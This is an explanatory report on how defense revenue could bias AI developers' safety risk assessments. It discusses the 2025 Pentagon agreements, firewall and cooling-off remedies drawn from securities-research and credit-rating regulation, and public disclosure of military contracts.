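# Safeguards against defense-revenue bias in AI developers' risk assessments

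## How could defense revenue distort a developer's risk assessment?

Frontier AI developers build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. Before a developer releases a model, its own staff test whether the model could help someone do severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. Several developers also sell their models to armed forces, which buy them to become more capable. A risk assessment might reasonably measure that same gain in capability as a danger. The developer then has to judge how dangerous it is to provide the capability its customer is paying for.

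Defense-revenue bias is any distortion of a developer's risk assessment caused by money it earns, or hopes to earn, from military customers. The developer could understate a danger so that no safeguard interferes with a sale, or overstate what a model can do so that a buyer wants it. Military uplift is how much a model adds to a person's or state's ability to plan, build or use weapons, or to fight.

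### Five decision points

A risk assessment is the developer's whole process, not just its tests, and bias can enter at five points: choosing domains, setting thresholds, testing, deciding and publishing. Developers describe this process in a frontier AI framework, a document in which a company states which severe risks it tests for, its thresholds and its responses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are two examples. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was changing its framework.

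A developer's risk assessment begins with the choice of which domains to cover. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible path to harm, and tests must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological threats are in a lower tier, which OpenAI studies but does not yet track. Conventional weapons such as missiles and armed drones are in neither tier, nor are they in the list of risks that OpenAI (2026) gave when it published a separate framework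 for legal compliance in May. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compared the company's choices with a published catalog of AI risks whose weapons category includes lethal autonomous weapons, and found requests to evaluate cyber, chemical and biological capabilities.

Anthropic names weapons development among the fields in which automated research could disrupt the global balance of power, but for now it evaluates only automated AI research. It reasons that AI research is easier to assess, suits current models' strengths, and could by itself quickly bring on the other threats. These reasons are defensible, but a developer that wanted a military contract and feared an awkward finding could give the same ones, and a reader of its framework could not tell which motive lay behind them. Some developers give no reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers'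 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0% on how well it justified its exclusions, because the company had left out chemical, nuclear and radiological risks without explanation.

A developer that sets a risk threshold decides how much help counts as dangerous, and to whom. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry covers help to novices, and the danger OpenAI associates with it is terrorism by non-state actors. Help to a government's weapons program falls outside that wording. In March 2025, according to its log of policy changes, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Anthropic 2026). It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the nearest equivalent now concerns a "well-resourced team" working on novel chemical or biological weapons.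 Nothing in the log connects that change to defense sales, but the change shows how freely a company can redefine its own thresholds. A biased developer could use that freedom to count only help to terrorists as dangerous and exclude help to its own customers. Where a threshold sits matters because crossing it takes money and time. When OpenAI judged in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the rating brought a requirement for stronger safeguards, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains.

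Testing leaves room for bias because a model's score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk that it had seriously underrated its models to be low. Differences in effort can shift a result without anyone falsifying it. A team preparing a demonstration for a general may find considerable uplift from a model in which a team with two weeks and no military expert would probably find little.

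Executives decide whether to release a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, make the final call. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, are informed afterward, and they must approve the decision only when the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the risk. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. The executives responsible for revenue therefore also judge risk, and one of them could read an ambiguous test result leniently in the week a bid is due. Anthropic's officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, which might catch a bad contract or might expose the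 officer to pressure from the people who want it signed.

The last decision is what to publish. Anthropic issues a public Risk Report every three to six months and may redact it for reasons that include national security restrictions and contractual obligations to third parties. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly. A developer could still accept a confidentiality clause in a defense contract and later cite it as grounds for withholding a finding on military uplift. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

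### The July 2025 agreements

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced the four best-known military deals, which were awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each. The office wanted "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. The announcement gave few terms. The fullest public account is The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of often heavily redacted documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit.

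The Pentagon was buying military uplift from all four companies. They agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with intended uses ranging from warfighting and intelligence to logistics.

Under the agreements, the companies could receive data sets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they would brief officials on their models' performance and where the technology was heading, comment on the department's AI strategy, and send engineers and policy experts to simulated crises. The data sets are close to what a safety team would need to measure military uplift, so these developers may be better able to measure it than any outside researcher. The agreements also describe the briefings as a way to inform the "development / release of technologies",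 although the risk assessment is supposed to settle the question of release.

Another clause, which bears directly on the conflict of interest, called for the companies to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", according to The Intercept. This meant predicting the dangers that their own future products might pose. The rationale given in the contracts is that the developers have advanced forecasting methods and that their knowledge would help the Pentagon avoid strategic surprise.

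One critic of this arrangement is Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. Khlaaf told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and also a "subversion of democratic processes", because it lets them settle life-and-death questions that belong to the public. Khlaaf considers the forecasts so far light on evidence and focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. Khlaaf wants independent assessment instead, and described it as a long-standing core requirement for military and safety-critical systems in comments on the original awards, republished by the AI Now Institute.

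Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, base their argument on the difference between measuring a risk and accepting it. They take this distinction from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found formal risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with quantifying a danger, and that society then decides how much of it to tolerate. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper bound of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. No elected body has set a comparable figure for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West contend that developers have set their own thresholds instead.

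The clause has some merit because developers know their unreleased models better than anyone else does, and the Pentagon would be worse informed without their input. The reported wording also does not make their forecast the only assessment. Khlaaf's objection is strongest where officials rely on the forecast instead of independent testing. The objection does not depend on bad faith, since a seller describing the dangers of its goods to a buyer has a reason to slant the description, whether or not it does so. It does not establish whether any of the four companies has done this.

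### Why a small share of revenue can matter

$200 million is now a modest sum relative to a developer's income. Anthropic filed its prospectus for a stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to figures from the filing reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The agreement's $200 million ceiling is about 1.2% of that. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Bloomberg for third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which makes the ceiling 0.6% of revenue over nine months. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may pay under the whole agreement, so the share in any one year could be smaller still.

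Anthropic took in only $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, so when it signed the contract, the ceiling was worth a sixth of its revenue from the previous six months.

Even a small contract can influence a company's judgment if larger ones might follow. The best evidence is the revenue estimates Anthropic's executives had to give in March 2026, when the company sued over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it in a dispute about limits on military use. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, a Reuters summary of the court filings, existing and expected Defense Department contracts were worth more than $150 million a year. The company expected annual recurring revenue from the whole public sector to exceed half a billion dollars in 2026 and reach multiple billions within five years.

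The losses could also spread well beyond the Pentagon. The executives warned that Anthropic might lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other firms that depend on the department. A partner working on a Food and Drug Administration project had already switched to a rival's model, which eliminated more than $100 million in expected revenue. Talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million had run into trouble. The chief financial officer estimated that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars in total. Anthropic had a strong incentive to present the damage as large because it was asking a court for relief, and its revenue later grew very fast. Still, the filings show what the executives feared, and fear of losing revenue can distort judgment even if the loss never happens.

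The value of political favor is harder to estimate. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). In June, Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, described a Commerce Department action that took two of the company's models offline. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that government actions and attitudes toward the company could reduce its revenue (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*). After seeing these events, even a developer that earns almost nothing from the armed forces may consider how officials in Washington would react to an unwelcome safety finding. Commercial pressure doesn't always determine what a developer does, since Anthropic refused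 the Pentagon's terms despite the money at stake. But that refusal concerned how a customer may use a model, not what a risk assessment found.

### A developer with a bid pending

A hypothetical developer is bidding for a $200 million contract to supply models for military planning. Its framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Someone on the safety team proposes adding conventional weapons and running a trial comparing how well people plan an attack or design an armed drone with and without the model. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) made a similar proposal to test the conflict capabilities of commercial systems with different users, such as college students and experienced military commanders.

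The trial would take months and need outside experts. If it found large uplift, the company might have to set a threshold and restrict the functions the customer wants, but it could also use the result as a selling point in its bid. Management decides not to run the trial.

The developer has defensible reasons for leaving military harms out of its framework. Armies already have planners and weapons designers, so the harm may not be "net new" in OpenAI's sense, and there is no agreed way to measure it. The exclusion is also common in the field. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls military applications an important part of AI safety governance but excludes them from its scope. Still, the pending bid may have tipped the decision, perhaps without anyone involved saying so or noticing. Outsiders can see only the framework's three domains, so they can't tell whether the bid influenced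 the choice.

Defense-revenue bias is hard to study, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a measurement of it at any AI developer. A researcher would need to compare assessments of similar models by companies with and without military income, or by one company before and after a contract. Both comparisons are difficult because the four companies in the July 2025 agreements signed at about the same time, their frameworks keep changing for other reasons, and tests that were never run leave no results to compare. Grading the published frameworks can show that a justification is missing, but not the motive for omitting it. The case for safeguards therefore rests on the financial incentive and on the effects of similar incentives in other industries.

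Four tests help in judging any proposed remedy:

1. Who pays the assessor? People whose salary or fees depend on the developer have a reason to please it.
2. What can the assessor see? Test results alone would not expose the problem in the hypothetical case. An assessor would also need to know which tests the company considered and dropped, and what it was bidding for at the time.
3. What can the assessor stop? Advice that executives may reject is weaker than binding authority, the power to stop or condition a release, or to compel a correction, without the developer's consent.
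4. What does the public learn? A problem that an assessor finds and reports only to management may stay where it is.

Without a remedy, the bidding developer does badly on nearly all of them. It pays its own assessors, who can see the model and the test results but not necessarily the terms of the bid. They cannot block a release that the chief executive wants, and the public learns only which three domains the company chose to test.

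## Can a firewall keep government sales away from safety evaluation?

A firewall is a set of rules that keeps one part of a company from influencing another through reporting lines, pay, staffing or information. At an AI developer, it would separate the people who sell models to governments from the people who assess how dangerous those models are. The company would still do both jobs, so a firewall is easier to adopt than most remedies but limited in what it can achieve.

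The best-studied example comes from investment banks. Their research analysts tell investors which shares to buy, while their investment bankers earn fees from the companies that issue those shares. In 2003 and 2004, US authorities accused 12 firms of letting bankers pressure analysts into writing flattering research. The firms paid more than $1.4 billion and accepted reforms under the Global Research Analyst Settlement. *Securities Research* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes the terms. The firms had to physically separate the two departments and stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue or bankers' opinions. Bankers could no longer help decide which companies analysts covered, and analysts could no longer help win banking business. The two departments could communicate only in designated circumstances.

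### What the rules would cover

Under a firewall, an AI developer's head of safety evaluation would report to someone with no sales target. Nobody in government sales could choose which domains the company tests, set a threshold or edit a finding. The rule on choosing domains matters most for the hypothetical developer with a $200 million bid pending, because its problem was a trial that never ran. The rule would stop the sales team from arguing against the trial, but not the chief executive, who runs both departments and also wants the contract.

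Under a firewall, an evaluator's bonus could not depend on government revenue, and sales staff could not contribute to the evaluator's performance review. Investigators alleged that before the settlement, analysts' pay at the banks partly reflected how much they had helped the bankers, and that bankers evaluated the analysts' performance.

Under a firewall, sales staff could not discuss a pending evaluation with the people running it, see draft results, or promise a customer a release date that depends on those results. Evaluators would stay out of sales pitches and would not defend deals. People can cross that line with good intentions. According to The Information, chief executive Sam Altman, head of national security partnerships Katrina Mulligan, and Boaz Barak, a member of the technical staff who has focused on AI safety, tried to reassure some OpenAI employees who were worried about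 the company's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. This is not evidence that the deal affected Barak's technical work, but a safety researcher who has vouched for a contract in front of colleagues may find it harder to report later that the model is too dangerous for the contracted use.

A total ban on contact between the sales and evaluation teams would do harm, because evaluators need military knowledge. Under the July 2025 agreements, developers could receive the Pentagon's test data sets and briefings on its missions. An evaluator without them would have to guess what a military planner might ask of a model. The banks had a chaperone monitor communication between research and banking. Similarly, a developer could have a compliance officer attend each exchange, record who asked for what, and send the log to someone outside both teams.

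Such a log would help with requests like one The Intercept found in the Pentagon's contract papers. Two documents indicated that the Defense Department had asked OpenAI to minimize how often its model refused military requests. The department and OpenAI said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contained no such provision. A reviewer could use the log to check whether anyone had passed the request to the safety team and what the team did about it.

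No frontier developer appears to have published a firewall of this kind. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frontier AI frameworks name the people who recommend safeguards and approve releases, but naming them doesn't limit who may influence them. Anthropic's closest provision is its Responsible Scaling Officer's review of major contracts, which brings safety and sales together instead of separating them. Developers may have stricter internal rules, but outsiders can't check them because they aren't public.

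OpenAI has published limits on military use. Its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits apply to the customer, so OpenAI could enforce all of them while its sales staff pressured its evaluators.

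### People who change sides

A developer could impose a cooling-off period that keeps anyone who joins from the Pentagon, or transfers from its own sales team, out of risk assessments for a year or two. OpenAI's recent appointments help show what such a rule would need to cover.

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army who had left the Pentagon two months earlier, as senior counselor for national security modernization. According to *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026), Driscoll had pushed the Pentagon as secretary to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor of information technology at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI hires senior officials to strengthen its relationship and business with government agencies.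 Lee also thought the appointment could raise concerns about conflicts of interest.

Federal law already restricts former senior officials from lobbying their old departments, generally for at least a year. This protects the government but does little to protect a developer's evaluators from the influence of a colleague who knows the customer well and wants the customer served. OpenAI's announcement gave Driscoll no role in assessing risk, but it said Driscoll would help unspecified internal teams "understand the operational needs of global national security institutions". Such a briefing could improve a test of military uplift by making its tasks realistic, but it could also teach evaluators to regard a dangerous capability as something the customer needs. A sensible rule would allow the briefing with a chaperone present and keep Driscoll out of decisions on domains, thresholds and release.

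Caroline Zier's case is harder for a rule based on time. Broadband Breakfast describes Zier as OpenAI's lead for national security strategic initiatives, although *Caroline Zier*, a profile by the professional network LCWINS, gives the title as deputy lead for national security policy. Zier was previously deputy chief of staff to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, according to the Atlantic Council's *Caroline Zier*. Austin left office in January 2025, so a one-year wait from that date would have expired long ago. Yet Zier's current job combines military policy with questions of risk, and Broadband Breakfast listed Zier as a speaker on a December panel about AI and catastrophic risk. Someone in that position can know a great deal about both subjects. A firewall would have to limit the role, regardless of when the person left government.

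The same applies to Mulligan, who was chief of staff to an earlier Army Secretary, Christine Wormuth, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan*. Mulligan's job is to build partnerships with national security customers, so the rule on contact with evaluators is the important one.

Army Reserve officers who work for developers serve both sides at once, so a waiting period can't start until one of the two jobs ends. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI granted $200m US defence contract for ‘warfighting and enterprise’* (2025) reported the commissions alongside OpenAI's Pentagon award and said their purpose was to develop new military technology. The remedy for such dual roles is recusal. A product chief who holds a commission would stay out of release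 decisions for models that the Army is buying. That would be a heavy restriction, since a product chief normally helps decide when models come out.

OpenAI's engineers may also move between government work and safety evaluation. Under an amendment dated February 27, 2026, which The Intercept obtained, the company will embed engineers with the military, and they may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. An engineer who returns from six months with such a command would be unusually qualified to test military uplift, but would also have spent those months trying to make the model useful to that command. The company could let that engineer design test tasks but have others score the results.

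The hope of a future job can bias people's judgment before they change jobs. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who forecast banks' earnings. When a bank was a possible future employer, analysts' first forecasts of the year were relatively optimistic and their last relatively pessimistic. This helps the bank, because early optimism makes it look good and a low final forecast is easy to beat. The pattern was stronger after the 2003 settlement, and analysts who showed more of it were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank. A developer that separated sales from safety but let evaluators transfer freely into well-paid government work could create the same temptation.

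### The conflict that procurement law won't let a firewall cure

US procurement law has a developed set of ideas about companies with divided interests, which it calls organizational conflicts of interest. GAO helped to shape them because it also decides bid protests, the complaints that companies file over federal contract awards. In a 1995 decision, *Aetna Government Health Plans*, it sorted the conflicts into three kinds:

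- Unequal access to information: while working on one contract, a company obtains nonpublic information, such as a rival's prices, that would help it win another.
- Biased ground rules: a company helps to write the requirements for a contract and then bids on it. A developer that advises the Pentagon on AI strategy might recommend requirements that its own models happen to meet.
- Impaired objectivity: a company has to give the government a judgment that could affect its own other interests.

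The central issue in the *Aetna* case was impaired objectivity. A firm that helped the Defense Department evaluate bids for a military health care contract was affiliated with a company that the winning bidder planned to use as a subcontractor. GAO accepted that a firewall may resolve unequal access to information but found it almost irrelevant to impaired objectivity. It repeated the point in 2008 in *Nortel Government Solutions*.

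A firewall can prevent a company's bidding team from gaining an unfair advantage by keeping a rival's price list away from it. But separating evaluators from the rest of the company doesn't remove the company's financial interest in their findings, because they still work for it. Agencies therefore address impaired objectivity in other ways, such as giving the affected work to an independent subcontractor or excluding the company from it. In cases of biased ground rules, agencies usually exclude the company from the later competition, since a firewall can't undo an advantage already written into the requirements.

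A developer that forecasts the dangers of its own products for the Pentagon, as the July 2025 agreements provide, is close to a textbook case of impaired objectivity, and an internal firewall would not fix it under GAO's reasoning. However, the law may not apply, because the Pentagon made OpenAI's award as an "other transaction" for prototypes, a flexible form of agreement that falls largely outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rules for government purchasing. Procurement law also protects the government as a buyer. A developer that tests a model under its own frontier AI framework is not selling that assessment to anyone, so no contracting officer would examine the conflict. GAO's reasoning therefore has no legal force for most of a developer's risk assessment, though it is still useful as an argument.

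The federal rule on organizational conflicts of interest is changing. In January 2025 the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA proposed new provisions on these conflicts (Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2025). Three months later, an executive order started a rewrite of the entire Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). In the first phase, a council publishes model text for each part, and agencies adopt it through temporary departures from the old rules, called class deviations. Formal rulemaking follows in the second phase (Wiley, *Decoding the FAR Overhaul*), and it was still under way in April 2026 (George Mason University, *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2026). A proposal of June 23, 2026 covers the part on improper business practices and individual employees' personal conflicts of interest (Greenberg Traurig,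 *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity Specific Process*). For now, the text that applies to a purchase depends partly on the buying agency's deviation. GAO's view of firewalls comes from its decisions and probably does not depend on how the new text arranges the subject.

### What happened to Wall Street's analysts

The evidence on the 2003 settlement is more favorable than one would expect from GAO's logic, given that the banks kept both businesses. In a 2012 report, GAO reviewed ten studies of the settlement and related rules. Six examined whether analysts became less optimistic, and five of those found that they had.

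*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared recommendations from November 2000 to August 2002 with those from September 2002 to the end of 2004. In the earlier period, analysts were more likely to recommend a stock if their own firm had recently underwritten the company's securities (helped sell them to investors). In the later period, this affiliation no longer made an optimistic recommendation more likely, but affiliated analysts were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Recommendations overall also became less informative.

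The remaining reluctance to report bad news is worrying for AI, where reporting bad news is the main purpose of a risk assessment. A firewall might stop sales staff from getting evaluators to falsely declare a system safe, but still leave evaluators slow to report that a system is dangerous.

Falling share prices complicate any before-and-after comparison from those years. In one study that GAO reviewed, the ratio of buy to sell recommendations reached 35 to 1, then began a steady fall in mid-2000 and was 3 to 1 by June 2003. Ten of the firms signed the settlement only in April 2003, so much of the fall happened before the settlement could have caused it. The collapse of technology stocks had given analysts other reasons to be pessimistic.

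Larocque, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller addressed this problem in a later study by comparing banks with each other. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) summarizes their work. They measured how far each recommendation from 1998 to 2009 departed from the median for the same stock. They then compared analysts whose banks underwrote the company's shares or debt, or advised it on mergers, with analysts whose banks did no such business with it. They also separated the 12 firms in the settlement from other banks.

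Before the settlement, both groups of banks favored their clients. Afterward, the bias at the 12 sanctioned banks fell by as much as 81%, and it was gone by the end of the period. The bias that remained in the first years came from analysts hired before the settlement, while new analysts showed none. At the other banks, both old and new analysts continued to favor clients, even though industry-wide rules also required those banks to separate research from banking.

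Larocque and colleagues concluded that punishment had raised the expected cost of biased research at the sanctioned banks, and that the industry-wide rules had been largely ineffective at large banks outside the settlement. But the settlement's terms were also stricter than the industry's rules in some respects, which may explain the difference, and the study can't fully separate the two effects. Either way, the result does not favor a voluntary firewall at an AI developer, which would lack both a regulator's penalties and terms negotiated by outsiders.

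The banks were also inspected by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Between 2005 and 2010, FINRA carried out 791 examinations that covered the research rules and found deficiencies in 309 of them, most of them technical. In a separate set of 36 examinations at the settlement firms, one firm disclosed that its electronic barrier had failed to block messages between research and banking staff for nearly nine months. Independent monitors had already judged every settlement firm's procedures adequate. An AI developer's firewall could fail for just as long, and outsiders might never learn of the failure if no one examined the firewall.

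The settlement is now over. On December 5, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, agreed to end the settlement's remaining requirements, subject to court approval (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). A court order of December 16 ended them for Merrill Lynch, according to records collected by NYU. FINRA's Rule 2241, a general rule from 2015, remains in force. It bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and it bars analysts from soliciting banking business.

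Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that the change could corrupt research again, especially because it removed the chaperone requirement. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, defended the decision in an essay, *Time to Move On*. He pointed out that Rule 2241 covers more than 250 firms that the settlement never did, and that firms may still use chaperones. Levitt had cited an analyst at a firm outside the settlement who improperly sought business from a company planning to sell shares in 2014. Cook answered that analysts at several settlement firms did the same for that offering, so the settlement had not prevented it. Cook was defending FINRA's own rule, but this is a fair point. The long study of the 12 banks ends in 2009, so it can't show whether the newer rule works better than the ones it replaced.

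### Credit ratings and the sale of other services

Credit rating agencies are closer to AI developers in one respect, because their ratings can trigger rules. Investors and regulators use ratings to decide what a pension fund may buy, much as a developer uses thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. The agencies earn most of their revenue from the companies whose debt they rate, and many also sell those companies consulting or risk-management services.

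Since 2015, the SEC's Rule 17g-5 has prohibited a credit rating agency from issuing a rating if someone who helped determine it also took part in selling the agency's services or was influenced by sales considerations. The prohibition also covers the staff who develop rating methods. That coverage is relevant to AI developers because they can be biased in choosing what to test, long before anyone runs a test. In 2022, S&P agreed to pay $20 million to settle SEC charges under the rule that its commercial staff had pressed analysts over the rating of a mortgage-backed security.

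Another part of the rule forbids a credit rating agency from rating its own work, such as a complex security it helped design. An AI developer rates its own work every time it assesses one of its models.

Rules like these can stop a salesperson from pressing an analyst. India provides evidence on whether they also stop the revenue from influencing the analyst's assessment. From 2010, its securities regulator made rating agencies disclose which of the companies they rated also paid them for other services. In *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, Baghai and Becker (2018) used these disclosures to study 7,083 firms between 2010 and 2015, of which 473 had bought other services. The big international agencies had large stakes in several of the Indian ones. In 2014, S&P's parent company held 67% of CRISIL, Moody's held 50% of ICRA, and Fitch owned all of India Ratings. Agencies that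 sold other services did so through separate subsidiaries, behind firewalls.

Baghai and Becker compared the credit ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. An agency that also sold the company other services rated it 0.3 notches higher, on average, than an agency that did not. A notch is one step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB+. The gap grew with the amount paid and was particularly large near the cutoffs that matter for regulation and contracts. Companies that paid for other services had ratings about three notches higher than those that did not, but that comparison is misleading because financially strong companies buy more consulting.

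Among companies with the same rating, those that paid the agency for other services defaulted more often within a year, and those that paid more defaulted more often still. This suggests that the higher ratings were inaccurate, rather than reflecting something good the agency had learned about its clients through consulting.

The average payment was only about 1.65 million rupees a year, roughly $30,000 at the time, which supports the earlier point that a modest contract can matter. The study shows that bias can persist despite a firewall. It can't show that the firewalls were useless, because every agency that sold other services had one and the bias might have been worse without it. Some firewalls were also incomplete. In the United States, the analysts who produced ratings also carried out a paid service that told companies how a planned merger or share repurchase would affect their rating,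 according to a 2003 SEC report that Baghai and Becker cite.

Researchers can't repeat this study on AI developers. Several credit rating agencies rate the same company, and a default eventually exposes a generous rating. But usually only the developer sees an AI model before release, and a missed finding on military uplift may never come to light. The incentives also differ, because the Pentagon is paying for a capable model, not a favorable assessment.

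### The interest that remains

The settlement barred banks from basing analysts' pay on banking revenue, but pay could still depend on the whole firm's profits, much of which came from banking. State regulators, investors and academics told GAO that analysts therefore knew a negative rating could cost them money. A consumer group said that only a ban on firms doing both research and banking would end the conflict of interest.

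AI developers' staff often hold shares in their employer, which gives them a stake in every contract. Suppose an evaluator at Anthropic owns shares worth $2 million. The $200 million ceiling on the company's Pentagon agreement was about 0.6% of its revenue over nine months. If the shares rose by the same percentage, the evaluator would gain $12,000, which is a weak temptation. But a dispute with the US government that reduced the company's value by a tenth would cost the evaluator $200,000. A developer could pay its evaluators in cash instead of shares, but this would make recruitment harder, and they would still depend on the company for their salaries and careers.

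A firewall can still block direct pressure of the kind investigators found at the banks, where bankers influenced analysts' pay and their choice of companies to cover. Rules against that conduct give an evaluator grounds to refuse a request and a place to report it. Two of the settlement's monitors conceded that physically separated analysts and bankers could always meet elsewhere, but their reports suggest that the separation reinforced the idea that the two were not supposed to talk. At the bidding developer, a sales director who wanted to stop the trial of military uplift would have to break a written rule or persuade the chief executive to cancel the trial, and the chief executive would then be responsible for that decision.

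## What can the public learn about defense contracts, and does disclosure reduce bias?

Outsiders can't see whether people inside a company respect its firewall, but if a developer discloses its defense revenue, they can read its risk assessment with the conflict of interest in mind. No single document currently shows what a frontier developer earns from armed forces and for what work. Readers have to piece this together from award announcements, spending databases, company statements, securities filings, court papers and freedom-of-information requests.

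### Award announcements and spending databases

The Pentagon made the July 2025 agreements and their $200 million ceilings public from the start. But a ceiling reveals little about how much money is paid. The Pentagon reported in its notice of OpenAI's award that it committed just under $2 million at signing, about 1% of the maximum.

The same notice described the award as an "other transaction" agreement for a prototype, and Anthropic used the same term when it announced its own award. Google's and xAI's agreements share much of the prototype language, so they are almost certainly other transaction agreements too. Congress allowed the Pentagon to use these flexible agreements partly to attract technology companies that avoid normal government contracting.

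Deals made as other transactions are harder for the public to follow than ordinary contracts. An ordinary contract consists largely of standard clauses published in regulations, but the parties to an other transaction negotiate most of its terms, so a reader has to see the agreement itself. Federal reporting law, written mainly for contracts and grants, does not clearly require agencies to post other transactions on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending site. The statute authorizing these agreements also lets the Pentagon withhold a company's proposal, and any business plan or technical information submitted in confidence, from freedom-of-information requesters for five years.

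Some spending never appears in a public database. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) explain that intelligence bodies within the Defense Department may classify part or all of their AI spending, and that the armed forces keep their inventories of AI systems secret. Toh and Ayoub conclude that the public record gives only a partial picture of what the military buys.

Toh and Ayoub also describe a deal that someone searching award records for a developer's name could miss. In January 2026, the Pentagon helped launch a $100 million contest for technology that directs swarms of drones on a commander's orders. The software company Applied Intuition leads one successful entry, which would use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into instructions for machines. If the Pentagon pays Applied Intuition and Applied Intuition pays OpenAI, the award record may show only the first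 payment.

### What companies choose to publish

OpenAI published parts of its February 2026 agreement to deploy models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that the excerpts were short and that a spokesperson, when asked for specific contract language, sent only links to earlier public statements. Readers had to rely on the company's account of how the excerpts fit into the rest of the contract.

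Even this partial disclosure helped change the agreement. The original restricted surveillance using "private information", which left room for the government to analyze personal data bought from commercial brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). After widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording within days, and the version in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Outside readers could point out the gap because OpenAI had published the relevant limit. They had no way to examine the clauses OpenAI withheld, and nothing it released described how the deal related to its safety testing.

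A developer may also be unable to disclose how customers use its models. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, Amodei did not know. A company can publish a contract's stated purpose, but it may have no record of how the customer then used its models.

### The 10% rule

Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, which brought it under the disclosure rules for companies that sell shares to the public. US accounting standards require such a company to report when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue. The whole federal government counts as one customer, so a company can't avoid the threshold by treating the Army and the Navy separately.

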